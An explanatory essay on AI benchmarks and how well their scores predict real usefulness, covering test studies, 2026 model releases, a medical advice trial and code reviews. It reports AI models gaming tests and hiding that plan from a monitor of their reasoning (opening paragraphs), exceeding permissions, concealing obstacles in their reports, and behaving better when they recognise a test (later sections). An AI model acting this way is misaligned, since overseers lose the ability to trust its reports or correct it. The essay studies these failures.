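Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) described a more blatant case in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*. A reasoning model they were training on programming tasks learned to make the tests report success without writing working code. The plan was often explicit in its written reasoning, and a second model that read the reasoning caught many instances. When the researchers also penalised the model for reasoning of this kind, it kept cheating, but the plan no longer appeared in its reasoning.

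*ImpossibleBench* (2025) directly measures how often models ignore instructions to pass tests. It alters programming tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model can pass only by ignoring them, and leading models often did.

Developers now look for this behaviour before release. The system card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, a document on testing and safety, has sections on reward hacking during training and on impossible tasks (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

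Overoptimising a reward model and exploiting a software test are similar failures, but a bad test is often easier to repair. A developer can add cases, hide some of them from the model or check whether the code works in a real project. The danger is greatest when a benchmark uses the same weak tests as training. An exploit then raises both the reward and the benchmark score, so the developer has no independent measurement that would expose it.

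### PostTrainBench

The explicit goal in PostTrainBench is to raise a benchmark score. An AI agent gets a base model, one target benchmark, a graphics processor and ten hours to post-train the model to score as high as it can. Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) describe the set-up in *AutoTrainess* and use it to test their own agent software. It has four base models with between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and seven benchmarks covering competition and grade-school mathematics, science, programming, calling software functions, health questions and chat (tested with Arena-Hard).

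Each benchmark counts towards the total with a weight of

$$w_i = \frac{1}{s_i^{\text{instruct}} - s_i^{\text{base}}}$$

where the two scores are those of the developer's own instruction-tuned model and of the base model. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1. If official tuning lifts one benchmark by 20 points and another by 80, the first counts four times as much, so an agent gains most from progress where ordinary post-training achieves little.

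| Who did the post-training | Weighted score |
|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with basic tools | 12.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with AutoTrainess | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 with basic tools | 23.2 |
| GPT-5.4 with AutoTrainess | 26.9 |
| The models' own developers | 51.1 |

The best agent closed about 45% of the gap between the base models and the official versions. It should have had an easier task, because each of its models had to do well on only one test, while the official models had to serve many purposes. But it had only ten hours on one processor, which was a severe handicap. GPT-5.4 is also well behind OpenAI's models of late 2026, so these scores probably understate what agents can now do.

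The agents tailor their training to the benchmark. AutoTrainess requires an agent to study the benchmark's scoring script and chat template before formatting its training examples, and to remove examples that might leak test questions. In the first two hours, the agents spent much of their effort matching the benchmark's prompts and finding similar data. Some of the early gain therefore probably comes from familiarity with the task, since a base model average of 7.5 leaves a lot of room to improve by learning how to answer.

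PostTrainBench is meant to measure how well agents do a piece of AI research, so none of this is a fault in the benchmark. The score is good evidence about the agent but much weaker evidence about the small model it trained, which may be useless outside the one test it was trained for.

### What the November 2026 releases report

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The results published with them fall into four groups. These groups overlap because a program can check some agent tasks, but people have to judge others.

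| Kind of result | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with checkable answers | Humanity's Last Exam, 74.2%; chart reading, 73.4% | Second to Fable 5.2 on a hard set of physics problems |
| Agent tasks | Software projects, 69.9%; computer use, 89.3%; business workflows, 51.4% | 5.2 points above GPT-6 Astra on multistep professional work |
| Preference or expert judgement | 1,785 in head-to-head comparisons of office work; experts' marks for biology reports | First in a test of 3D design marked by people |
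| Behaviour | Reward hacking, honesty, attempts to escape a test environment | Failure to report obstacles, evasion of monitoring, resistance to misuse |

Model announcements emphasise agent tasks. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives 15 lines of scores, and only two, Humanity's Last Exam and the chart test, are conventional sets of questions. MMLU and GSM8K don't appear. Most of the other lines measure whether the model can finish a piece of work, such as finding known security flaws or designing a protein within 24 hours. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* likewise presents the model as "A new standard for professional work".

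Scores on older kinds of test are now so high that new models can hardly improve on them. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar puzzles.

Anthropic and OpenAI compete on some of the same tests. Terminal-Bench-Science gives an agent scientific research to carry out on a computer. Anthropic announced a score of 74.6% for Fable 5.2, compared with 68.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Eight days later, OpenAI announced a score for GPT-6.2 Astra that was 9 points above GPT-6 Astra's, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) also ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first on this test, but ranks Fable 5.2 first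 on the company's overall index.

Developers have also begun to compete on the cost of a score. OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, the test of professional work, at 5% of the cost. It added that Fable's result left out nine tasks on which a fallback model had replaced it. Cost also depends on the effort setting, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Fable cost an average of $6.72 per task at high effort on FrontierCode 2.0, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real project to accept. At maximum effort it cost $44.70 per task and scored lower than at the setting just below.

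Preference has kept a smaller place, and it still disagrees with checklists. AA-Briefcase marks office work both against written requirements and in head-to-head comparisons:

| Model | Written requirements met | Head-to-head rating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 66.1% | 1,785 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 61.8% | 1,611 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.2% | 1,800 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 61.5% | 1,669 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 52.0% | 1,569 |

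Carbon and Opus 5.5 met almost the same share of the requirements, but if the ratings use the standard Elo scale, judges would prefer Opus's work in about 75% of comparisons. Something that the requirements don't mention, perhaps clarity or presentation, made a large difference to the judges. A developer who trained a model only to meet the requirements would have no reason to improve it.

Experts' judgement can also be much less favourable than a percentage score. In Anthropic's biology exercise, teams used Mythos 5.2 to write research reports. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without the model, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic concluded that the model was good at reviewing literature and analysing data but poor at judging which ideas were new.

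Behaviour tests appear mostly in system cards, and a lower score on them is often better. OpenAI built one for GPT-6 Astra to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its permissions. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section called "Blocker Deception", about models that hide whatever stopped them from finishing. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing its work, although the two did about equally well on most alignment tests.

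These results are harder to trust than a mathematics score, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge examined the model's internal activity and found that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of conversations, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic barely estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, so readers can't tell whether the other results look too good or too bad.

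What companies publish is only indirect evidence of what they train for, but the pattern fits a method that works best where success can be checked. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 "on verifiable tasks", but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. GPT-6.2 had impressive benchmark results, yet early testers complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and work that stopped too soon. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that OpenAI said some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but acknowledged that the experience of using the model could still be better.

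## Do benchmark scores predict how useful a model is?

Benchmark scores predict fairly well which of two very different models people will prefer, but they predict poorly when both models are strong. They are even worse at predicting what people achieve with a model's help. In a trial of medical advice, models working alone named a relevant illness in about 95% of cases, while people using the same models did so in at most about a third.

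### Benchmarks and preference in four Llama 2 models

The most encouraging evidence comes from Meta. *Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) compared 160 benchmark scores with human ratings of four Llama 2 chat models, with 7, 13, 34 and 70 billion parameters. Paid annotators read each model's answers beside GPT-3.5's and rated their preference on a seven-point scale. The prompts resembled ordinary use, such as asking how to make minestrone or how to word a complaint to a neighbour more kindly.

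Most benchmark scores rose with the ratings. The link was especially strong for HellaSwag, the ARC science questions and several MMLU subjects, including nutrition and sociology. But ratings for safety, and for prompts meant to provoke dishonest or harmful answers, mostly fell as benchmark scores rose. Ratings for help with language and for open questions showed no clear link with most benchmarks.

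Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that more capable models may be easier to lead into bad answers, or that safety tests may be poor. Either way, a company that chose among these four models by average benchmark score would have picked one that annotators rated relatively badly on safety.

The study used more than 2,000 annotators, but each correlation is calculated from only four points, one for each model. With four points, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two measures that ranked four models at random would produce the same order one time in 24. The researchers compared 160 benchmarks with 55 categories of human rating, so chance alone could produce about 370 identical rankings among the 8,800 pairs.

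They also found that three underlying dimensions account for all the correlations, and they interpret the largest as general ability. But an analysis of four models can't produce more than three dimensions, whatever the tests measure, so finding that three are enough is not evidence about the models' abilities.

Finally, they tried to predict each model's human ratings from its benchmark scores, using a formula fitted to the other three models. The predictions were mostly close. They had about 150 benchmark scores to predict from but only three models to fit the formula to, and they warn against reading much into its success.

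### Reweighting the questions for larger models

A much larger study, *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (Gutierrez, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026), reached a less favourable conclusion. It used results for more than 4,000 models on about 21,000 questions from five benchmarks, including MMLU Pro, GPQA and MATH, to test whether a model's overall accuracy matched its rank for helpfulness or honesty.

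Nobody could collect human votes on thousands of models, so reward models scored every model's responses to IFEval instead. IFEval is a separate set of prompts with checkable instructions, such as writing a rap without certain words.

The researchers then looked for a better way to add up the benchmark questions. An ordinary benchmark gives each question the same weight. They let the weights vary, so that model $i$ scores

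$$s_i = \sum_m w_m x_{i,m}$$

where $x_{i,m}$ is 1 if the model got question $m$ right and 0 if it didn't, and $w_m$ is the question's weight. They fitted the weights to the reward model's ranking with the same loss that developers use to fit a reward model to human choices, applied to whole models instead of single answers. A weight can be negative, in which case a correct answer lowers the model's score.

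They learned the weights from smaller models and tested them on 142 models with about 70 billion parameters or more. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

| Simulated preference | All questions equal | Best single task | Reweighted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness (ArmoRM) | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.71 |
| Helpfulness (a GPT-2 reward model) | 0.04 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
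| Honesty (ArmoRM) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Honesty (DPA) | 0.19 | 0.49 | 0.66 |

With equal weights, the more helpful of two large models had the higher benchmark score 54% of the time by ArmoRM's ranking and 48% by the GPT-2 model's, close to the 50% expected by chance. Reweighting raised these figures to 78% and 62%. But the single task that best matched the GPT-2 model's ranking did as well as the reweighted questions at predicting it.

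Both reward models were meant to judge helpfulness, but weighted benchmark scores could be fitted to one's rankings far more closely than to the other's. At least one reward model must therefore be a poor substitute for human judgement, and the study can't show which. Reward models also make errors, such as favouring confident wording, and benchmark weights fitted to their rankings may reproduce those errors.

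Question weights can predict a ranking of models without explaining it. In a separate check, Gutierrez and colleagues fitted weights to a ranking of models by physics scores. Some of the most heavily weighted questions were about a teacher's lost gradebook and a rap, while several geometry problems had a weight of zero.

The method also needs a lot of data, roughly 1,000 models and 5,000 questions. The right twenty models would have been enough, but the researchers found no way to identify them in advance. The method also needs a trustworthy ranking to start from. A company that already has one for its own use may have little need for the benchmark, except to estimate where a new model would rank.

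### How differences in size raise a correlation

Part of the disagreement between the two studies probably comes from the range of model sizes. Larger models can both score higher on benchmarks and be more useful, so the two can correlate across a wide range of sizes but much less among models of similar size. Similarly, shoe size predicts reading ability across a primary school, because older children have bigger feet and read better, but it predicts almost nothing within a single class.

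Suppose a benchmark score and a human rating each consist of an effect of size, which they share, and other influences that they don't. If $S$ is the variance that comes from size and $E$ the variance from everything else, the correlation between the two is

$$\rho = \frac{S}{S+E}$$

If we invent values of 4 for $S$ and 1 for $E$, the correlation is 0.80. Among models of similar size, $S$ might drop to 0.2, which would lower the correlation to 0.17 even with the same benchmark and raters.

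Llama 2's largest chat model has ten times as many parameters as its smallest, and Meta trained all four in much the same way. Gutierrez and colleagues' hardest test used only large models from many developers. When they tested random sets of models of all sizes, equal weighting did much better. Its correlation with ArmoRM's helpfulness ranking rose from 0.15 to between 0.50 and 0.61, and its correlation with the GPT-2 model's ranking rose from 0.04 to between 0.26 and 0.38.

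Those figures are still well below what the Llama 2 study would suggest, so size can't be the only cause. Reward models may disagree with people, and the two studies used different benchmarks and prompts. Developers also differ in how much they train their models to answer test questions, which can raise a benchmark score without making the model more pleasant to use. Four models from one company would differ little in this.

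The benchmark average is useful for deciding between a small model and a large one, but it does little to help most buyers comparing leading models, because those models have similar scores.

### A trial of medical advice

Preference is only a proxy for usefulness, because a person can like an answer and still make a bad decision based on it. To measure decisions, researchers have to give people a task and check what they decide.

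In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) did this with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each person read descriptions of symptoms, such as a sudden severe headache, and imagined having them at home. They then chose one of five actions, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they were considering. Three doctors had agreed on the right action for each of ten cases, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

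The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine or a trusted website. The researchers also gave the full case descriptions directly to the models.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, on average | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

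People assigned a model chose the right action about as often as people who weren't, but the odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher in the group without an assigned model.

The transcripts show two places where the models' knowledge got lost. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of conversations, often because people had left out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 transcripts that Bean and colleagues read closely, the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, and a doctor would have asked for the rest.

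The second loss came when people chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of these were correct. The final answers were hardly more accurate than the suggestions as a whole, so people couldn't reliably tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones.

The scoring may exaggerate the gap somewhat. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. People named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more would have had more chances to be correct. This doesn't affect the more important comparison between people with and without a model.

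Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 relevant questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did when using them. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users succeeded.

The researchers also replaced the people with a language model that played the patient. Simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their results on individual cases did not predict which cases people would find hard. A developer who tested a medical chatbot only on simulated patients would have been too optimistic about how well real people would do with it.

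The trial ran from August to October 2024, so the models it tested are now old, and newer ones may respond with better questions. The participants were also reading about symptoms rather than feeling them. The trial still shows that a high score on medical questions doesn't guarantee that a model will help its users, because the score doesn't measure how the model performs in conversation with them.

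Later work suggests that the design of that conversation can be improved. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes an experiment offered to 5,960 American adults through Google's health app. Some used a chatbot with minimal instructions, and others used one of two versions of an agent that led them through preparing for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and the agents' users more often felt prepared. Everyone had some kind of chatbot, so the study can't show whether having one is better than having none. Feeling prepared is also a weaker result than making the right decision.

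### Code that passes its tests

Benchmarks seem likely to predict usefulness well in programming, since a program can run the code and check the result. SWE-bench Verified uses real problems reported to open-source software projects. The model receives the project's code and a description of the problem, and writes a change to the code, known as a patch. Automatic tests then check that the patch fixes the problem and that everything else still works.

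Human maintainers, who decide what goes into a project, also apply other standards. In March, METR (2026) reported that four maintainers from three of these projects had reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The reviews covered 95 problems and five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

Maintainers don't always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the ceiling and divided the models' approval rates by it, so a model with 34% approval would get an adjusted score of 50%.

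Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. The models' average score was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the patches than when the automatic tests did. Some rejected patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or failed to fix the original problem, and the tests had missed these faults.

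Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that a project's tests may check for one particular fix and so reject a different solution that works. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that 5–10% of the benchmark's tasks were flawed. In a smaller check, METR had maintainers review patches that had failed the tests. They found a valid patch for only one of 27 problems, so overly strict tests probably had little effect on METR's result.

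METR doesn't conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code, because each had a single attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review. Better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The result is a reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% can resolve 60% of real software problems.

Training that rewards only passed tests also gives a model no reason to write cleaner patches.

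It has proved difficult to measure directly how AI tools affect programmers' work. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers took about 20% longer when they could use AI tools. It began a new experiment that August with more people and newer tools. METR (2026) reported in February that the new data were unreliable, mainly because many developers refused to take part if it meant working without AI on some tasks. The people most likely to refuse may be those who gain the most, so the experiment probably underestimates the benefit. Their refusal suggests that they find the tools useful, though people can be wrong about how much time a tool saves them.

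### Tests built from professional work

Some evaluations are meant to close the gap by using tasks that people do for a living. The best known is GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and engineers, supplied 1,320 tasks based on their work. Tasks usually come with reference files and require a finished product, such as a legal brief, a care plan or a set of slides.

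Another professional from the same occupation then compares the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which is which. The main score is the share of comparisons the model wins or ties. In the first results, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, at just under 48%. OpenAI reported 83% for its own GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

This design addresses two objections to ordinary benchmarks, because the tasks are work that somebody would pay for and the judges are qualified to notice mistakes that an ordinary voter would miss. But the score is still a win rate, so the appearance of the work can affect it. OpenAI observed that in the first round Claude was especially strong in formatting and layout, while GPT-5 did better on accuracy.

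GDPval also gives the model a complete description of the job and the relevant files, much like the part of the medical trial in which the models read the full case. An office worker who forgets to mention a constraint, or can't tell which of the model's figures is wrong, may get much less out of the same model. METR suspects that its warning about unreviewed code also applies to tests of this kind, and mentions GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

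A benchmark score of 83% doesn't mean that a model can do 83% of a job. Much of a job is working out what needs doing, and the harm from one failed task can outweigh the benefit of several successes.

### Being right every time

An average score also doesn't show whether a model's successes are dependable. If a model has a 95% chance of getting any given customer's refund right, every refund needs checking, whereas if its errors are known to be limited to refunds from abroad, only those do.

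*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistently models answer questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The test has 544 questions in 136 families of four, and the questions in a family differ only in details such as names, order or layout.

The researchers put each question to a model six times. If $c$ of $n$ answers are correct, the chance that $k$ answers drawn from them are all correct is

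$$\text{pass}^k = \binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

Pass^k requires all k answers to be correct, whereas pass@k requires only one. A model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has a pass@4 of 100%, because any four of those answers include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four answers are entirely correct. For a family, the researchers multiply the four questions' pass^4 scores, so one unreliable question can sharply lower the family's score.

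| Model | Correct on one try | Correct on four tries at all four questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The top five models scored 96–98% on a single try, the usual measure, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time. Small gaps between models also became large ones. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than 7 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on the usual measure and 29 points behind on the stricter one, although 4.4 points of its shortfall came from refusals.

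Some drop in score is inevitable when a test requires 16 correct answers in a row. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors had been random, its score would have fallen from 97.8% to about 70%. It fell only to 92.4% because the errors kept recurring on the same few questions. Recurring errors are better for users than random ones because users can learn which tasks go wrong and avoid them.

About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting partly overlapping objects. More reasoning helped little with these errors. Switching Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high effort raised its strict score from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on vision questions.

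Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of a panel of earlier models had got it wrong. The test therefore concentrates on known weak spots, and these figures don't estimate how often a model fails at easy tasks in general. People answered 91% of the original questions correctly on one try, which is below the top models. Nobody tested how consistent people were across repeats and variants.

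The medical trial contains a more worrying inconsistency. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An average score would count this as one success and one failure, even though the second person could have died by following the advice.

Consistency matters even more when a model works through many steps without supervision. If each of 20 steps succeeds 98% of the time, and any failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds only 67% of the time. A model that notices and corrects its own errors can do better, so a test of single answers isn't enough to predict how well it will perform.

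### When a model recognises a test

All these comparisons depend on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. This is least likely to hold for tests of conduct, such as whether an agent deletes files without permission, because a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would.

Let $a$ be the share of tests that a model recognises, $f_1$ its failure rate when it recognises a test and $f_0$ its failure rate when it doesn't. The measured failure rate is then

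$$f_{\text{test}} = a f_1 + (1-a) f_0$$

Suppose an agent falsely claims to have checked its work in 10% of the tasks it treats as real and 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 40% of tests, the developer will measure a false-claim rate of 6.8%. If a new version recognises 80%, the measured rate will fall to 3.6%. The developer might announce that false claims have fallen by almost half, while users, whose tasks are real, still encounter them 10% of the time.

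These numbers are invented, but models can be aware that they are being tested. Developers' reports in 2026, such as Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, treat this awareness as normal in their strongest models. It could even make a model look worse than it is, if the model takes risks in a test because it believes nobody can be harmed.

More realistic tests help only until models learn to recognise them. Records of real work avoid this problem, which is one advantage of rankings based on users' own sessions, such as Arena's Alignment Index. But a developer can collect those records only once people are using the model, which is too late to help it decide whether to release the model.
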